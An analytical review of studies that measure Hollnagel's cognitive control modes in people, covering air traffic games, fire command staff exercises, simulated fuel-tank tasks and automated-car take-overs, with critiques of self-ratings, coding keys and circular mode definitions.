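Kim and colleagues studied 37 people who played a simulated air traffic control game at four levels of task demand over three sessions, which let the researchers follow the effect of experience. They measured performance from the game's logs and used questionnaires to measure control mode and perceived cognitive resources, meaning how much mental capacity people felt they had available. Perceived cognitive resources is a broader measure than subjectively available time, because a player may have two minutes before the next aircraft arrives and still lack the mental capacity to use them.

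The questionnaires were behaviour-anchored, meaning that the answers described things people do instead of giving only labels or numbers. An invented item for tactical control might read, "I worked out the order of the next few landings before giving instructions," and one for opportunistic control, "I dealt with whichever aircraft was closest to trouble." Players can recognise such behaviour without learning Hollnagel's terms, and two players who choose the same answer are more likely to mean the same thing. Players still have to remember the run accurately and report it honestly.

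Players felt that they had fewer resources when the task was more demanding and more resources as they gained experience. Their control became more strategic as both resources and experience increased. Kim and colleagues also reported that perceived resources mediated the effect of task demand on control mode, meaning that demand affected the mode at least partly by changing the resources players felt they had.

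A mediation analysis usually estimates two links. One is the effect of demand on perceived resources. The other is the relationship between perceived resources and control mode among runs with the same demand. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect. If one extra level of demand lowers the resource rating by 0.5 points, and each point of resources goes with 0.4 points of planfulness, then the indirect effect is a drop of 0.2 points in planfulness. (These numbers are invented.)

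Planful control was associated with higher performance when players had plenty of resources and the task was complex. Performance declined when players chose planful modes despite feeling short of resources. Kim and colleagues recommended training people to monitor their own resources and choose a control mode that matches them.

### Two different ways to plan too much

Feigh and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for poor results in the airline task, but their over-optimistic student wrongly believes there is enough time for an elaborate plan, while the mismatched player in the air traffic game *reports* having too few resources and plans anyway. An over-optimistic player would report plenty of resources along with planful control, so the questionnaires would show a good match. To identify that player, researchers need a measure of resources that does not depend on the player's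 opinion.

The airline experiment had such a measure, because the time limits were real, but its evidence for over-optimism is thin. Many of the poor solutions came from students who rated themselves as scrambled, as opportunistic in the 8-minute runs, or as tactical in the 3- and 13-minute runs. Of these, only tactical control in the 3-minute runs is an obvious case of trying to do too much. Thirteen minutes was the second-longest limit and should have been enough for tactical control. Over-optimism should also produce unfinished solutions in particular, but the scoring grouped these with solutions that broke the rules.

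Other research makes the general idea plausible. Feigh and colleagues pointed to a 2002 experiment by Kip Johnson and colleagues in which participants replanning under time pressure sometimes switched to ambitious approaches that could not work in the time available. *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2006) drew on reviews of decision-making under time pressure. John Maule and Anne Edland had found relatively little evidence that more time leads to better decisions, and concluded that the effect depends on whether a person's strategy suits the situation. Eric Johnson, John Payne and James Bettman had concluded that simple rules of thumb can be more accurate under a time limit than the textbook method. This research doesn't rely on people rating their own control mode, but it also doesn't test whether Hollnagel's four modes are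 the right way to classify their strategies.

### Whether self-ratings can support the mismatch

Kim and colleagues took both mode and resources from the player's own answers. Anything that shifts both answers together will make them look related. Suppose that a player's real resources and real planfulness vary independently from run to run, each with a variance of 1. Suppose also that the player's mood, with a variance of 0.5, raises or lowers both ratings by the same amount:

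resource rating = real resources + mood

mode rating = real planfulness + mood

The correlation between the ratings is then 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33, although the things they are supposed to measure are unrelated. Mediation would also appear here, because demand lowers resources, mood links the resource and mode ratings, and the product of these two relationships is above zero.

Kim and colleagues describe their findings as within-person evidence. Comparing players with themselves is better than treating every run as a separate observation because it removes the effect of stable habits, such as always choosing the top half of a scale, though not the effect of moods that change between runs. A player who has just directed two aircraft into each other may feel both overwhelmed and disorganised, regardless of which came first.

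The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Spare capacity may allow someone to plan, but planning also creates spare capacity, since a player who has already spaced out the next six arrivals has less to do when they appear. COCOM includes this loop, because a correct action makes people feel they have more time. Ratings of resources and mode from the same run would be related in either case, but ratings at several points during the run would help show which changed first.

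The performance finding is better supported than the mediation finding because the scores came from the game's logs, so a general tendency to give high ratings could not change them. But players may have used their scores to decide how to answer. Someone who did badly may decide afterwards that they must have been overloaded, but still describe their approach as planful because they like to see themselves that way. This would produce runs with low resources, planful control and poor scores even if planning did no harm. The risk is greatest when people answer after learning how the run went, as the students in the airline experiment did.

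Planning is the problem only if planful players do worse than opportunistic players who are equally short of resources and face equally difficult traffic. Suppose planful players average 80 points when they have ample resources and 50 when they don't. If opportunistic players with few resources also average 50, the shortage explains the drop and planning is harmless. There may be few runs to compare, because players mostly became less planful when they felt short of resources. Those who kept planning may have been unusual in other ways, such as being less skilled at the game.

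The ratings are reasonable evidence that people experience control differently as time, demand and practice change, but weak evidence that choosing the wrong mode causes poor performance. An experiment could test the causal claim by assigning the mode. In half the runs, players would have to compare three complete plans before giving an instruction, and in the other half they would deal with the most urgent aircraft first. The experimenters would also set how much time and spare capacity the players had, perhaps by adding a second task. If comparing plans helped in the easy runs and hurt in the pressured ones, the evidence that a mismatched mode harms performance would no longer depend on self-ratings, which would be needed only to check that players had followed the instructions.

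When researchers can't assign the mode, they need a second source of information about it. They could check the resource ratings against physiological measures of strain, but these would reveal little about planning. In *The influence of task load on situation awareness and control strategy*, Friedrich, Biermann and colleagues (2018) inferred the strategies of nine air traffic controllers from their eye movements in a simulator, and found that the controllers adapted their strategies as the load increased. These strategies were not Hollnagel's modes, so a researcher would still have to work out which eye-movement patterns correspond to tactical or strategic control.

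Friedrich and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Probe questions about the situation gave more insight than the controllers' own assessments. Probe questions might also work for control modes. A researcher could stop the game and ask players what they would do if the next aircraft arrived five minutes late, instead of asking how strategic they were. Someone with a plan should be able to answer at once. But a few such questions might prompt players to start planning, so researchers would need to use them sparingly and compare the results with uninterrupted runs.

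## Combining observation with a questionnaire: fire command staff exercises

In Lindbom and colleagues' protocol, an evaluator codes a team's visible behaviour from video, and the team answers a questionnaire that also covers what an observer cannot see. A formula then combines the codes and answers into one control mode for each five-minute period. They tried the protocol on 22 Swedish fire officers in May 2010.

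An earlier experiment had shown the need for fixed rules. In the doctoral thesis *Escalation* (2012), Bergström recounts that the researchers watched teams run a simulated cruise ship in a storm and interpreted each team's control mode from how its members coordinated. Interpreting the modes took so much theoretical knowledge that the researchers could not expect other evaluators to reach comparable results.

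### The two exercises

The officers were halfway between novices and experts. They had years of experience commanding at accident scenes, but most had never worked on a commanding staff. This is a group at a head office that gathers information and suggests options to the officer in charge at the scene. An instructor on their nine-week course split them into two groups of eleven, one from northern Sweden and one from the south.

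Both groups did the same two exercises in the same order. In the first, which took about an hour, an aeroplane with 85 passengers had crashed near a remote lake. In the second, which took about two hours, a truck carrying hazardous goods had crashed at a motorway exit. Two people played the staff at the scene, and the group could reach them by telephone or radio. The officers learned their objectives only as each exercise went on, but a group that thought ahead could work out before anyone asked that it would need a weather forecast or the number of casualties the hospital could take.

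### From behaviour and answers to a label

For each five-minute interval, the evaluator marks four items, or enters "not observed" if the recording does not settle the matter.

| Observed item | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | None | Only what the moment requires | For now and later, from some sources | For now and later, from every available source |
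| Decision alternatives | There are none | Team accepts the first | Team evaluates them | Team evaluates them |
| Team follows a general procedure | No | No | Yes | No |
| An alarm, call or other strong signal interrupts plans | No | Yes | No | No |

The evaluator has to list the available sources and procedures before the session. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether a team has used every source.

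Afterwards, each officer answers the questionnaire alone, and then the whole group agrees on one set of answers. Only the group's answers count towards the label. They cover two or three long periods, such as before and after a particular event, so the same answers apply to many consecutive intervals. The evaluator fills in item 1b by checking how many of the goals the group listed also came up on the recording. The table gives the coding key and Group 1's answers for the part of the plane crash exercise that includes minutes 25 to 35.

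| Questionnaire item | Group 1's answer | Modes it counts towards | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We knew our goals and worked towards them | Yes | Tactical, strategic | No: scrambled, opportunistic |
| 1b. Number of goals listed and also stated aloud | Two | Opportunistic | One: scrambled. More than two: tactical, strategic |
| 2. We had enough time | No | Scrambled, opportunistic | Yes: tactical, strategic |
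| 3. We compared alternatives and chose the very best | No | Scrambled, opportunistic, tactical | Yes: strategic |
| 4. We evaluated the outcomes of our actions | No | Scrambled | Yes: opportunistic, tactical, strategic |
| 5. We could predict developments and plan ahead | No | Scrambled, opportunistic | Yes: tactical, strategic |
| 6. Extent of information seeking | For the moment only | Opportunistic | None: scrambled. For now and later: tactical, strategic |
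| 7. We followed rules and procedures we had learned | Yes | Tactical | No: scrambled, opportunistic, strategic |
| 8. We had enough time to use suitable procedures | No | Scrambled, opportunistic | Yes: tactical, strategic |

Each item carries one point. If an answer fits two modes, each gets half a point, and if it fits three, each gets a third. "Don't know" and "not observed" give no points. The evaluator then works out a score for each mode:

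score = observation points / 4 + questionnaire points / 9

Dividing by the number of items of each type keeps the nine questionnaire items from outweighing the four observed ones. Each interval gets the label of the highest-scoring mode, or of both modes if two tie.

### Minutes 25 to 35 of the plane crash

Between minutes 25 and 30, Group 1 looked into what resources other organisations could offer, because the officer at the scene had asked. The evaluator saw no other search for information and marked the first item opportunistic. The group also sent out rescue units that were supposed to cover the fire station, without discussing whether others were available, so the evaluator marked the second item opportunistic too. The third item was marked tactical because the group was using suitable staff tools, which counted as following a procedure. The evaluator could not observe the fourth item.

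In the next five minutes, the group had trouble sharing information internally and sought none. The evaluator marked information seeking as scrambled, the use of procedures as tactical, and the other two items as not observed.

On the questionnaire, scrambled control scored 2.8 points, opportunistic 3.8, tactical 1.8 and strategic 0.5. Opportunistic control in the first interval therefore scored 2/4 + 3.8/9, or 0.92. The first two columns below are Lindbom and colleagues' results, and the third is a recalculation with one mark changed.

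| Control mode | Minutes 25–30 | Minutes 30–35 | Minutes 30–35, with information seeking "not observed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 0.31 | **0.56** | 0.31 |
| Opportunistic | **0.92** | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Tactical | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |
| Strategic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The label fell from opportunistic to scrambled although the questionnaire answers were identical. Those answers gave opportunistic control the highest score, but it was only 0.11 above scrambled and 0.22 above tactical. One observed item is worth up to 0.25, so a single mark by the evaluator can override the combined result of all nine questionnaire items.

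The mark that decided the control mode for minutes 30 to 35 was also doubtful. Lindbom and colleagues found it hard to tell "no information seeking" from "not observed". They chose "no information seeking" when people were plainly sitting and waiting for information, and "not observed" when people were busy with other tasks. A group struggling with its internal communication could fall under either. If the evaluator had chosen "not observed", the same five minutes would have been classified as tactical, two modes higher.

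This instability comes partly from choosing the mode with the highest score, which ignores the order of the modes. In minutes 30 to 35, the evidence was split largely between scrambled and tactical control. If the evaluator ordered all the points from scrambled to strategic and took the median, the label would be opportunistic in all three columns of the table, and Group 1 would not be judged to have lost control at minute 30.

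Unobserved items also reduce the observation's weight. Bergström writes that the observation and the questionnaire carry equal weight, but this holds only if the evaluator can mark all four items. In minutes 30 to 35 there were two marks, so the observation supplied 0.5 of the 1.5 points available, or one third. Dividing by the number of items observed would restore equal weight. It would not have changed either label here, though scrambled would have exceeded tactical by a smaller proportion, 0.81 to 0.70.

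### Where the coding key pulls in different directions

The observation and the questionnaire score the comparison of alternatives differently. If the evaluator sees a team weigh its options, tactical and strategic control get half a point each. If the team then reports that it compared its options and chose the best one, strategic control gets a full point and tactical control gets nothing. The scores also differed when Group 1 sent the rescue units without discussion. The observation counted this as purely opportunistic, but the group's "no" to question 3 gave a third of a point to tactical control. Question 3 also combines two claims, since a team could compare several options carefully and still settle for one that was good enough.

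Answers about goals can conflict in a similar way. Some groups said they had worked towards goals but did not write any down. Lindbom and colleagues accepted the "yes" to question 1, which counts towards tactical and strategic control, but scored the zero goals under item 1b as scrambled. They noted that future users need a rule for such cases and suggested leaving item 1b blank. They also suspected that teams rarely set explicit goals, and considered rewording or dropping both items.

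The treatment of procedures matters most, because it makes strategic control very hard to record. Suppose a team has ample time, uses every source, compares its options, picks the best and plans for several outcomes, but also follows the procedure its instructor taught that morning. The observation and question 7 then each add a full point to tactical control and none to strategic control. If every other answer is what the key expects of a strategic team, the two modes tie at 0.94. If the team also leaves question 3 blank, tactical control scores higher.

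This is close to what happened in the exercises. Before each one, the officers heard an hour-long lecture on procedures and tools they were encouraged to use. Groups also skipped Question 3 or answered "don't know" more often than for any other question, probably because a commanding staff presents options and leaves the choice to the officer in charge. Lindbom and colleagues pointed out that the teams spent little or no time in strategic control, as Hollnagel would expect, but the study's coding key made that result likely whatever the teams did.

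In the key printed in Bergström's thesis, an alarm that interrupts the team's plans is a sign of both strategic and opportunistic control, while in the article's key it is a sign of opportunistic control only. The thesis version may be a misprint, since COCOM associates constantly reacting to alarms with a shortage of time. Anyone using the thesis key would split the point for each such interruption between two modes that are not adjacent.

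### What the four sessions showed

Group 1 spent most of the plane crash exercise in opportunistic control. It dropped into scrambled control three times and rose to tactical once, for five minutes each time. Group 2 stayed in tactical control throughout. In the truck exercise, both groups were mainly in tactical control, but Group 1 had two intervals between tactical and opportunistic, and Group 2 had one between tactical and strategic.

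These results match the opinions of people who were there. The instructors thought Group 2 generally did better than Group 1, and both they and the groups thought the second exercise went better than the first. Lindbom and colleagues took this as a sign that the protocol reflects reality. But the groups' opinions are weak support, because their questionnaire answers had helped to decide the labels. The instructors' opinions are more useful, but an instructor sat in the room with the evaluator during the exercises, so the evaluator may have picked up the instructor's impressions before coding the recordings.

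The improvement from the first exercise to the second has several possible explanations. By the second, the officers had practised for an hour and heard another lecture, and they were dealing with a truck accident instead of a plane crash. They also filled in the questionnaire after the instructor had discussed their performance with them, whereas the first time they had filled it in before the discussion. Praise from an instructor could easily change a "no" to a "yes" on whether the group had planned ahead. The officers also knew the questions by then. Lindbom and colleagues thought this made the answers more valid because people could reflect on the questions as they worked, but it could equally have taught them what a good answer looked like.

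Group 1 was also at a disadvantage in its first session because its questionnaire was in English. The officers had trouble understanding it, and someone had to translate it on the spot. The other three sessions used a Swedish version. Group 1's plane crash session was also the only one with a low control mode, and much of the evidence for that came from the questionnaire.

The people playing the staff at the scene made the exercise more stressful for a group that was coping well. If Group 2 faced more pressure than Group 1 and still stayed in tactical control, the groups may have differed more than their labels indicate. But because the groups did not face the same task, nobody can say how large the difference was.

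### Five minutes or ten

Lindbom and colleagues chose five-minute intervals, which were short enough to catch changes of mode but long enough for a team to look for information, compare options and follow a procedure. Longer intervals should leave fewer items unobserved. The researchers replotted all four sessions with ten-minute intervals but drew no conclusions from the comparison.

In the worked example, if an evaluator treated minutes 25 to 35 as one interval, it would contain a search for information needed at that moment, a decision made without discussion, and the use of a procedure. These are the same marks as for minutes 25 to 30, so the evaluator would label the whole interval opportunistic and miss the scrambled episode.

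Each of Group 1's three scrambled episodes lasted one interval. They may have been short lapses, which a ten-minute interval would hide, or they may have come from single doubtful marks, which a ten-minute interval would rightly smooth out. Readers can't tell which from the labels alone, but publishing the scores as well would let them see which labels rested on one mark.

The choice affects a team's overall assessment. The protocol averages the labels and also sorts sessions by whether the team lost control without regaining it, lost it and recovered, held the same mode, or moved up and stayed there. These categories follow COCOM's emphasis on holding and regaining a mode, but one wrong mark in the middle of a steady session is enough to classify the team as having lost control and recovered.

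The scoring rule can also produce large jumps, because a single mark can shift a team two modes. Lindbom and colleagues reported one fall straight from tactical to scrambled control, a move that Stanton and colleagues' coder recorded only three times in 280 changes of mode. The rule will occasionally create such a fall by itself.

### Reliability, and the missing link to outcomes

Lindbom and colleagues did not test whether evaluators agree in their ratings, and they said this must be done before the protocol is used for real assessments. Their trouble with "not observed" suggests that the observed items are not as "clear and unambiguous" as they described them, and only a second evaluator could show how much the ambiguity matters. High agreement on single items would not be enough, because two evaluators who differed on one item out of four could still put the team in different modes.

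The researchers also reported that eleven people moving about in several rooms made so much noise that the recordings were hard to analyse, and that synchronising the recordings took a long time. They recommended smaller groups and no more than two rooms. They advised against assessing complete beginners, except to compare them with experts, because the officers were unsure which procedures applied and did not state their goals. Questions 7 and 8, on rules and procedures, were among those that groups often left unanswered, perhaps for the same reason.

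The individual questionnaires could have provided some evidence about reliability. The group's "yes" to having enough time would be more credible if ten of the eleven officers had privately given the same answer than if six had. Lindbom and colleagues collected the individual answers partly to reveal such contrasts but did not report how much the officers agreed.

The study also did not check whether the group in the higher control mode got better results, such as getting casualties to hospital sooner or missing fewer of its objectives. Lindbom and colleagues considered this question outside the aim of the pilot, but very important for deciding whether measures of control should replace traditional assessments of behaviour. Bergström added that the sample was too small to give more than an indication, and that COCOM does not automatically imply that a higher, steadier mode means better performance.

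The researchers nonetheless claim some support for COCOM itself, because teams that lost control in an emergency ended up in opportunistic or scrambled control, as Hollnagel had predicted. This prediction could hardly have failed. The researchers identified a loss of control by a drop to a lower mode, and the teams were almost always in tactical or opportunistic control to begin with, so the only modes they could drop to were opportunistic and scrambled.

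### Medical emergencies

The pilot could not show whether the protocol works outside the fire service. *Assessing team performance in healthcare team training* (Berglund, 2012), a master's thesis that Bergström co-supervised, used it in courses where medical professionals practised emergency scenarios. Berglund ran a pilot study before the main study so that the protocol could be altered in between if necessary. Bergström wanted a version that instructors could use during a scenario and in the discussion afterwards, without losing too much of the theory.

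Berglund found that teamwork in medical emergencies relied heavily on procedures and guidelines, and that the assessments were consistent with COCOM. Berglund concluded that the protocol can be used in healthcare, although some limitations need further research.

The original coding key makes it hard to tell strategic from tactical control in medical emergencies. Three of its thirteen items concern procedures, and a team that follows a procedure earns full points for tactical control on two of them. A resuscitation team that works through its guideline while preparing for two or three ways the patient might deteriorate would at best tie between tactical and strategic. A team that recites the same guideline without looking beyond the next step would also be coded as tactical. Almost everyone in this field follows guidelines, so it is more useful to know whether a team is also planning ahead,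 which items about procedures don't measure. Evaluators would learn more by asking each team, partway through, what it would do if the current treatment failed.

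## Inferring control from performance and timing: fuel tanks and automated cars

Video coding and questionnaires both depend on somebody's judgement of how control looked or felt. Researchers could avoid this by inferring the control mode from data that a computer already records, such as performance or response speed. Feigh and colleagues tried the pace of mouse clicks, without success. Rauffet, Said and colleagues, in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload* (2020), used performance instead, assigning each student a mode according to the fuel levels in two simulated tanks.

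### Fuel levels as a sign of the control mode

The 20 students, all men aged 18 to 21, used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit tasks. Their main task was to keep two tanks at about 2,500 units while the engines drained them. They refilled these tanks from four others through pumps that could break down.

Each student did three seven-minute runs. The first three minutes of a run were fairly easy, and in the last four a long pump failure made the task harder. The first run had only the fuel task. The second added a panel of lights and dials to watch for faults, and the third added a moving target to keep centred. Rauffet and colleagues gave each part of each run a mode by these rules:

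| Control mode | Fuel levels during the period |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Both tanks stay between 2,000 and 3,000, and at least one peaks above 2,750 |
| Tactical | Both tanks stay between 2,000 and 2,750 |
| Opportunistic | At least one tank falls below 2,000, but not below 1,950, before the student acts |
| Scrambled | At least one tank falls below 1,950 or rises above 3,050 |

Pump failures made it harder to stay above the lower limit than below the upper one, so the researchers treated spare fuel as a sign of planning ahead. The rules have a clear advantage over video coding because two people who apply them to the same log should nearly always assign the same label. The exception is a tank that peaks at 3,020, because it fits none of the four rows.

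Agreement doesn't make the labels valid, though. A student who forgets to switch off a pump and lets a tank reach 2,990 counts as strategic, and one who remembers slightly later, at 3,060, counts as scrambled. Students were told to hold the tanks at 2,500, but a student who did exactly that could never count as strategic.

### What happened when the pump failed

The table shows how the labels changed from the easier part of a run to the harder part. It covers 56 runs. (The paper calls them participants, but only 20 people took part.)

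| Easier part / harder part | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 19 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Tactical | 9 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 26 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 56 |

Of the 23 strategic cases, 19 stayed strategic, but only 3 of the 26 tactical cases stayed tactical. Tactical labels were significantly less common in the harder part in all three runs. Scrambled labels were significantly more common in the harder part only in the run without a second task (p = 0.03).

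The amount of fuel already in the tank could explain much of this pattern. Suppose the broken pump makes a tank lose 150 units a minute (an invented rate). A tank that starts at 2,500 reaches the lower limit after three minutes and twenty seconds, within the four-minute period. A tank that starts at 2,900 would take six minutes, so the student could do nothing and still finish within the limits. That student would also keep the strategic label, because the tank was already above 2,750 when the harder part began. Building up that reserve may well have been good planning, but the second label adds no evidence that the planning continued.

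Rauffet and colleagues also concluded that people move through the modes in order, as Stanton and colleagues had found with the gas network, but Rauffet's counts give little support for this. Of the 30 changes of mode, 9 skipped at least one mode, including all four changes out of strategic control. The chance calculation used for the gas network predicts about 14 skips here. That difference is modest, and much smaller than the one the gas network teams showed.

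The problem may be the length of the periods. Feigh and colleagues, citing a 2004 study by Jobidon and colleagues, describe people as changing mode to keep control of a changing situation. A student could pass through all four modes in four minutes, but one dip below 1,950 would be enough for the whole period to be classed as scrambled.

The second task did not seem to harm control. Most students kept the mode they had shown in the first run or moved to a more effective one. Rauffet and colleagues attributed this to learning. But the labels depended only on the fuel task, and the researchers acknowledged that students may have protected the tanks by neglecting everything else. The harder part of each run also always came second, so the effect of the broken pump cannot be separated from any effect of tiredness or practice within the run.

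### Heart rate and oxygen in the brain

Rauffet and colleagues distinguished mental stress, the demands of the task, from mental strain, the effect of those demands on the person. They used two measures of strain.

The first was heart rate variability, which is how much the time between heartbeats varies. It tends to fall as mental workload rises. In the run with only the fuel task, it was about 24 milliseconds lower in the harder part. In the other two runs, it started lower and fell by about 11 milliseconds. Control mode did not help to explain these changes, and the researchers' procedure for choosing a statistical model left it out.

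The second measure, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, uses light sensors on the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying at the front of the brain. When brain cells there are more active, oxygenated haemoglobin should rise and deoxygenated haemoglobin should fall. Rauffet and colleagues compared tactical control with each of the other three modes at seven sensor positions. Oxygenated haemoglobin was lower in tactical control in all 21 comparisons, and 18 of the differences were significant at the usual 0.05 level, although Rauffet and colleagues report that all of them were. The sensors were close together on the same heads, so the 18 results aren't independent. Deoxygenated haemoglobin showed no significant differences, so only half of the expected pattern appeared.

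The researchers took the result to mean that tactical control involved less strain. The strain may instead have been lower because the task was easier, since 26 of the 29 tactical periods came from the easier part of a run. Their procedure included task difficulty as a possible explanation and dropped it, but with only three tactical periods in the harder part, the data could hardly distinguish the effect of control mode from that of difficulty. A fairer comparison would use only the easier part, which had 26 tactical and 23 strategic periods under the same conditions.

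Low oxygen doesn't always mean that a task is easy, either. *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance* (Bracken, Endsley and colleagues, 2020), which used the same set of tasks, describes blood flow at the front of the brain as rising with workload, then falling once a task becomes too difficult and people disengage. Operators probably hadn't given up during the tactical periods, because the tanks stayed within their limits. But anyone using the sensor alone to detect tactical control would have a problem, since a low reading could come from a comfortable operator or from one who had stopped trying.

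The students' NASA-TLX workload ratings are inconclusive. They did not correlate significantly with the physiological measures, but students gave them only after each full run, so each rating covered both the easier and the harder part.

Rauffet and colleagues hoped that such sensors could trigger help when an operator leaves tactical control. *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (Rauffet, Moga and Kostenko, 2024), a follow-up with 17 people, reported that physiological indicators can detect different modes. This would provide the automatic indicator Feigh and Pritchett were looking for, but only if the modes were identified correctly. If the mode labels are based on fuel levels, a sensor tuned to match them is an indirect measure of fuel levels, which the computer already has.

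### When good performance defines the mode

Rauffet and colleagues called tactical control the most efficient mode because it combined satisfactory performance with the lowest strain. The claim about performance is circular, because a period counted as tactical only if both tanks stayed within their limits.

Suppose one student thinks through which pumps might fail and prepares a backup for each, but misjudges the flow and lets a tank drop to 1,940. Another presses buttons with no plan and, by luck, stays between 2,100 and 2,700. The rules would classify the first student's control as scrambled and the second's as tactical. If the researchers then compare performance between modes, tactical control will look better, even though the student who planned did worse.

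The finding that task difficulty affects control mode has a similar weakness. A broken pump lowers the fuel level directly, and the fuel level determines the mode. The assigned modes would therefore get worse in the harder part even if every student kept planning exactly as before.

The objection doesn't apply to the heart rate result, which doesn't involve the modes. That result shows that harder conditions put the students under more strain, which is believable but isn't evidence for or against COCOM. The objection doesn't apply to the oxygen result either, since the forehead sensors were independent of the tanks and tactical periods could have had the highest readings. But that result shows only that brain oxygen differed between patterns of fuel level, not that those patterns are Hollnagel's modes.

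To test whether tactical control improves performance, researchers would need to identify the mode from something other than the result, such as the order of pump commands. They could check, for instance, whether a student had opened a second route before the first one failed. Scores on the warning lights and the moving target would also be a better measure of performance than the fuel level, because they aren't used to label the modes. Even then, a student might do well on the tanks and badly on the lights by giving the tanks priority.

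### Hollnagel's account of timing

Response times might seem to avoid this problem, because COCOM itself gives time a central place. Hollnagel (2017) divides the time a task needs into time to think, which covers recognising the situation, choosing and planning, and time to do, which covers carrying out the plan. People have to fit both into the time available:

time to evaluate + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

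People who spend too long thinking may have too little time left to act, while those who rush may do the wrong thing or do it badly. Hollnagel calls the balance between these risks the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. In *The ETTO Principle*, he also argues that limited capacity means being too slow for the time available, and is not a property of a person or system in isolation.

Suppose an automated car asks its driver to take over because the lane ahead is closed. The driver needs 3 seconds to see what is happening, 1.5 seconds to choose a response and 2 seconds to change lanes. The table shows four versions of the event, with invented times in seconds.

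| Situation | Evaluate | Choose | Act | Time needed | Time available | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-second warning | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Five-second warning | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Five-second warning, driver barely looks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Five-second warning, driver brakes first | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The driver is equally capable in the first two rows, but can cope only with the longer warning. In the third row, the driver saves time by hardly checking the road, and may swerve into another car. In the last row, braking for half a second delays the car's arrival at the closure by three seconds, which gives the driver time to check the road properly. This driver has a second to spare, as the driver in the third row does, but also knows whether the next lane is clear.

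The calculation uses actual times, but the control modes depend partly on how much time people think they have, so a researcher needs both figures to predict the mode from timing.

### Taking back control of an automated car

Real take-overs are harder to interpret. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Driving Performance After Self-Regulated Control Transitions in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied how people drive after taking back control at their own pace. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), analyses such take-overs in detail. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were 26 men and women aged 20 to 52, who drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour.

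In one condition the drivers watched the automation at work, and in another they read a magazine. When the car asked them to resume control, they could take as long as they liked. Eriksson compared the next 20 seconds of driving with ordinary manual driving on two measures: the car's position in the lane and the variation in steering angle. The thesis suggests how to read them together:

- Varied steering and an unstable lane position would indicate scrambled control.
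- Varied steering and a stable lane position would indicate opportunistic control.
- Steady steering and a stable lane position would indicate tactical control.

The drivers kept their place in the lane about as well as in manual driving, but their steering varied significantly more for the whole 20 seconds. Eriksson concluded that they were in opportunistic control and approaching tactical control. Drivers who had been reading took 1.6 seconds longer to take over, but then drove much like those who had been watching the road.

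Eriksson used the modes to interpret the results and did not measure them separately. The scheme has no cut-off between steady and varied steering and no pattern for strategic control. Eriksson also applied it to averages across all the drivers, so a group containing some tactical and some scrambled drivers could look opportunistic even if no driver was. Drivers may instead have steered more to test how the car responded after a period without touching the wheel, a possibility Eriksson considered, and this would be sensible preparation rather than a sign of poor control.

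The main conclusion was that drivers who set their own pace reach a higher level of control than drivers who have to take over by a deadline. Time pressure is a plausible reason, and it fits COCOM. But the experiment had no group with a deadline, so Eriksson compared its drivers with those in other studies, which used different warnings, traffic and measures.

The after-effects may also be smaller outside a simulator. In a later study on real roads, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), the after-effects were close to negligible, although drivers needed repeated practice before they could take over easily.

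### Letting the data form the groups

Researchers can avoid setting thresholds in advance by using clustering, in which a computer groups stretches of driving with similar measurements. Chauvin, Said and Langlois (2019), in *Does the Type of Visualization Influence the Mode of Cognitive Control*, clustered data from a driving simulator in which people had to navigate a route. They wanted to know whether an augmented reality head-up display, which overlays directions on the driver's view of the road, helped drivers. The clustering produced three patterns, and the researchers matched each to a control mode. They concluded that the display helped drivers avoid scrambled control but encouraged opportunistic control, with more anticipation than before, though still limited.

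This comes closer to measuring modes than Eriksson's approach does, because each pattern is a category that can be compared between displays. Naming the categories still requires interpretation. A clustering program groups runs by similarity, without information about what drivers intended, and it will usually find groups even when the underlying behaviour varies smoothly. Someone then has to decide that a group with, say, late braking and wrong turns should be called scrambled. If they choose that name because the driving was poor, the reasoning is circular again.

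*Augmented reality HUD vs. conventional HUD to perform a navigation task*, a 2023 experiment with 32 people, supports the conclusion about anticipation without depending on the names. Drivers with augmented reality made fewer errors and drove faster on average than those with a conventional head-up display, but the augmented reality display did not enable them to anticipate the next manoeuvre. Rules based on performance alone would probably miss that these drivers planned little.

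### Why a fast response does not identify the mode

The same problem affects response times. Suppose two drivers brake 1.5 seconds after a warning. One had noticed the queue ahead some time earlier and already decided to slow down, so she had almost nothing left to evaluate or choose. The other was looking at a phone and braked hard when the alarm sounded. A researcher couldn't tell from the response times alone which driver was ready and which acted on reflex.

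Fast responses often come from people who are not ready. Eriksson describes an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with five seconds' warning responded faster than those with seven, but then braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and sometimes stopped for no reason. *Analyzing the take-over performance in an automated vehicle* similarly reports that the drivers who changed lanes fastest also braked abruptly, had trouble understanding the display and kept looking at a game on a tablet after the request to take over. The researchers interpreted these drivers' control as scrambled or opportunistic, and interpreted control as tactical when drivers took time to analyse the situation.

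A slow response is ambiguous too. Eriksson thought the magazine readers used some of their extra 1.6 seconds to assess the road, which would have helped them drive as well as the others did. But they also spent some of that time putting down the magazine.

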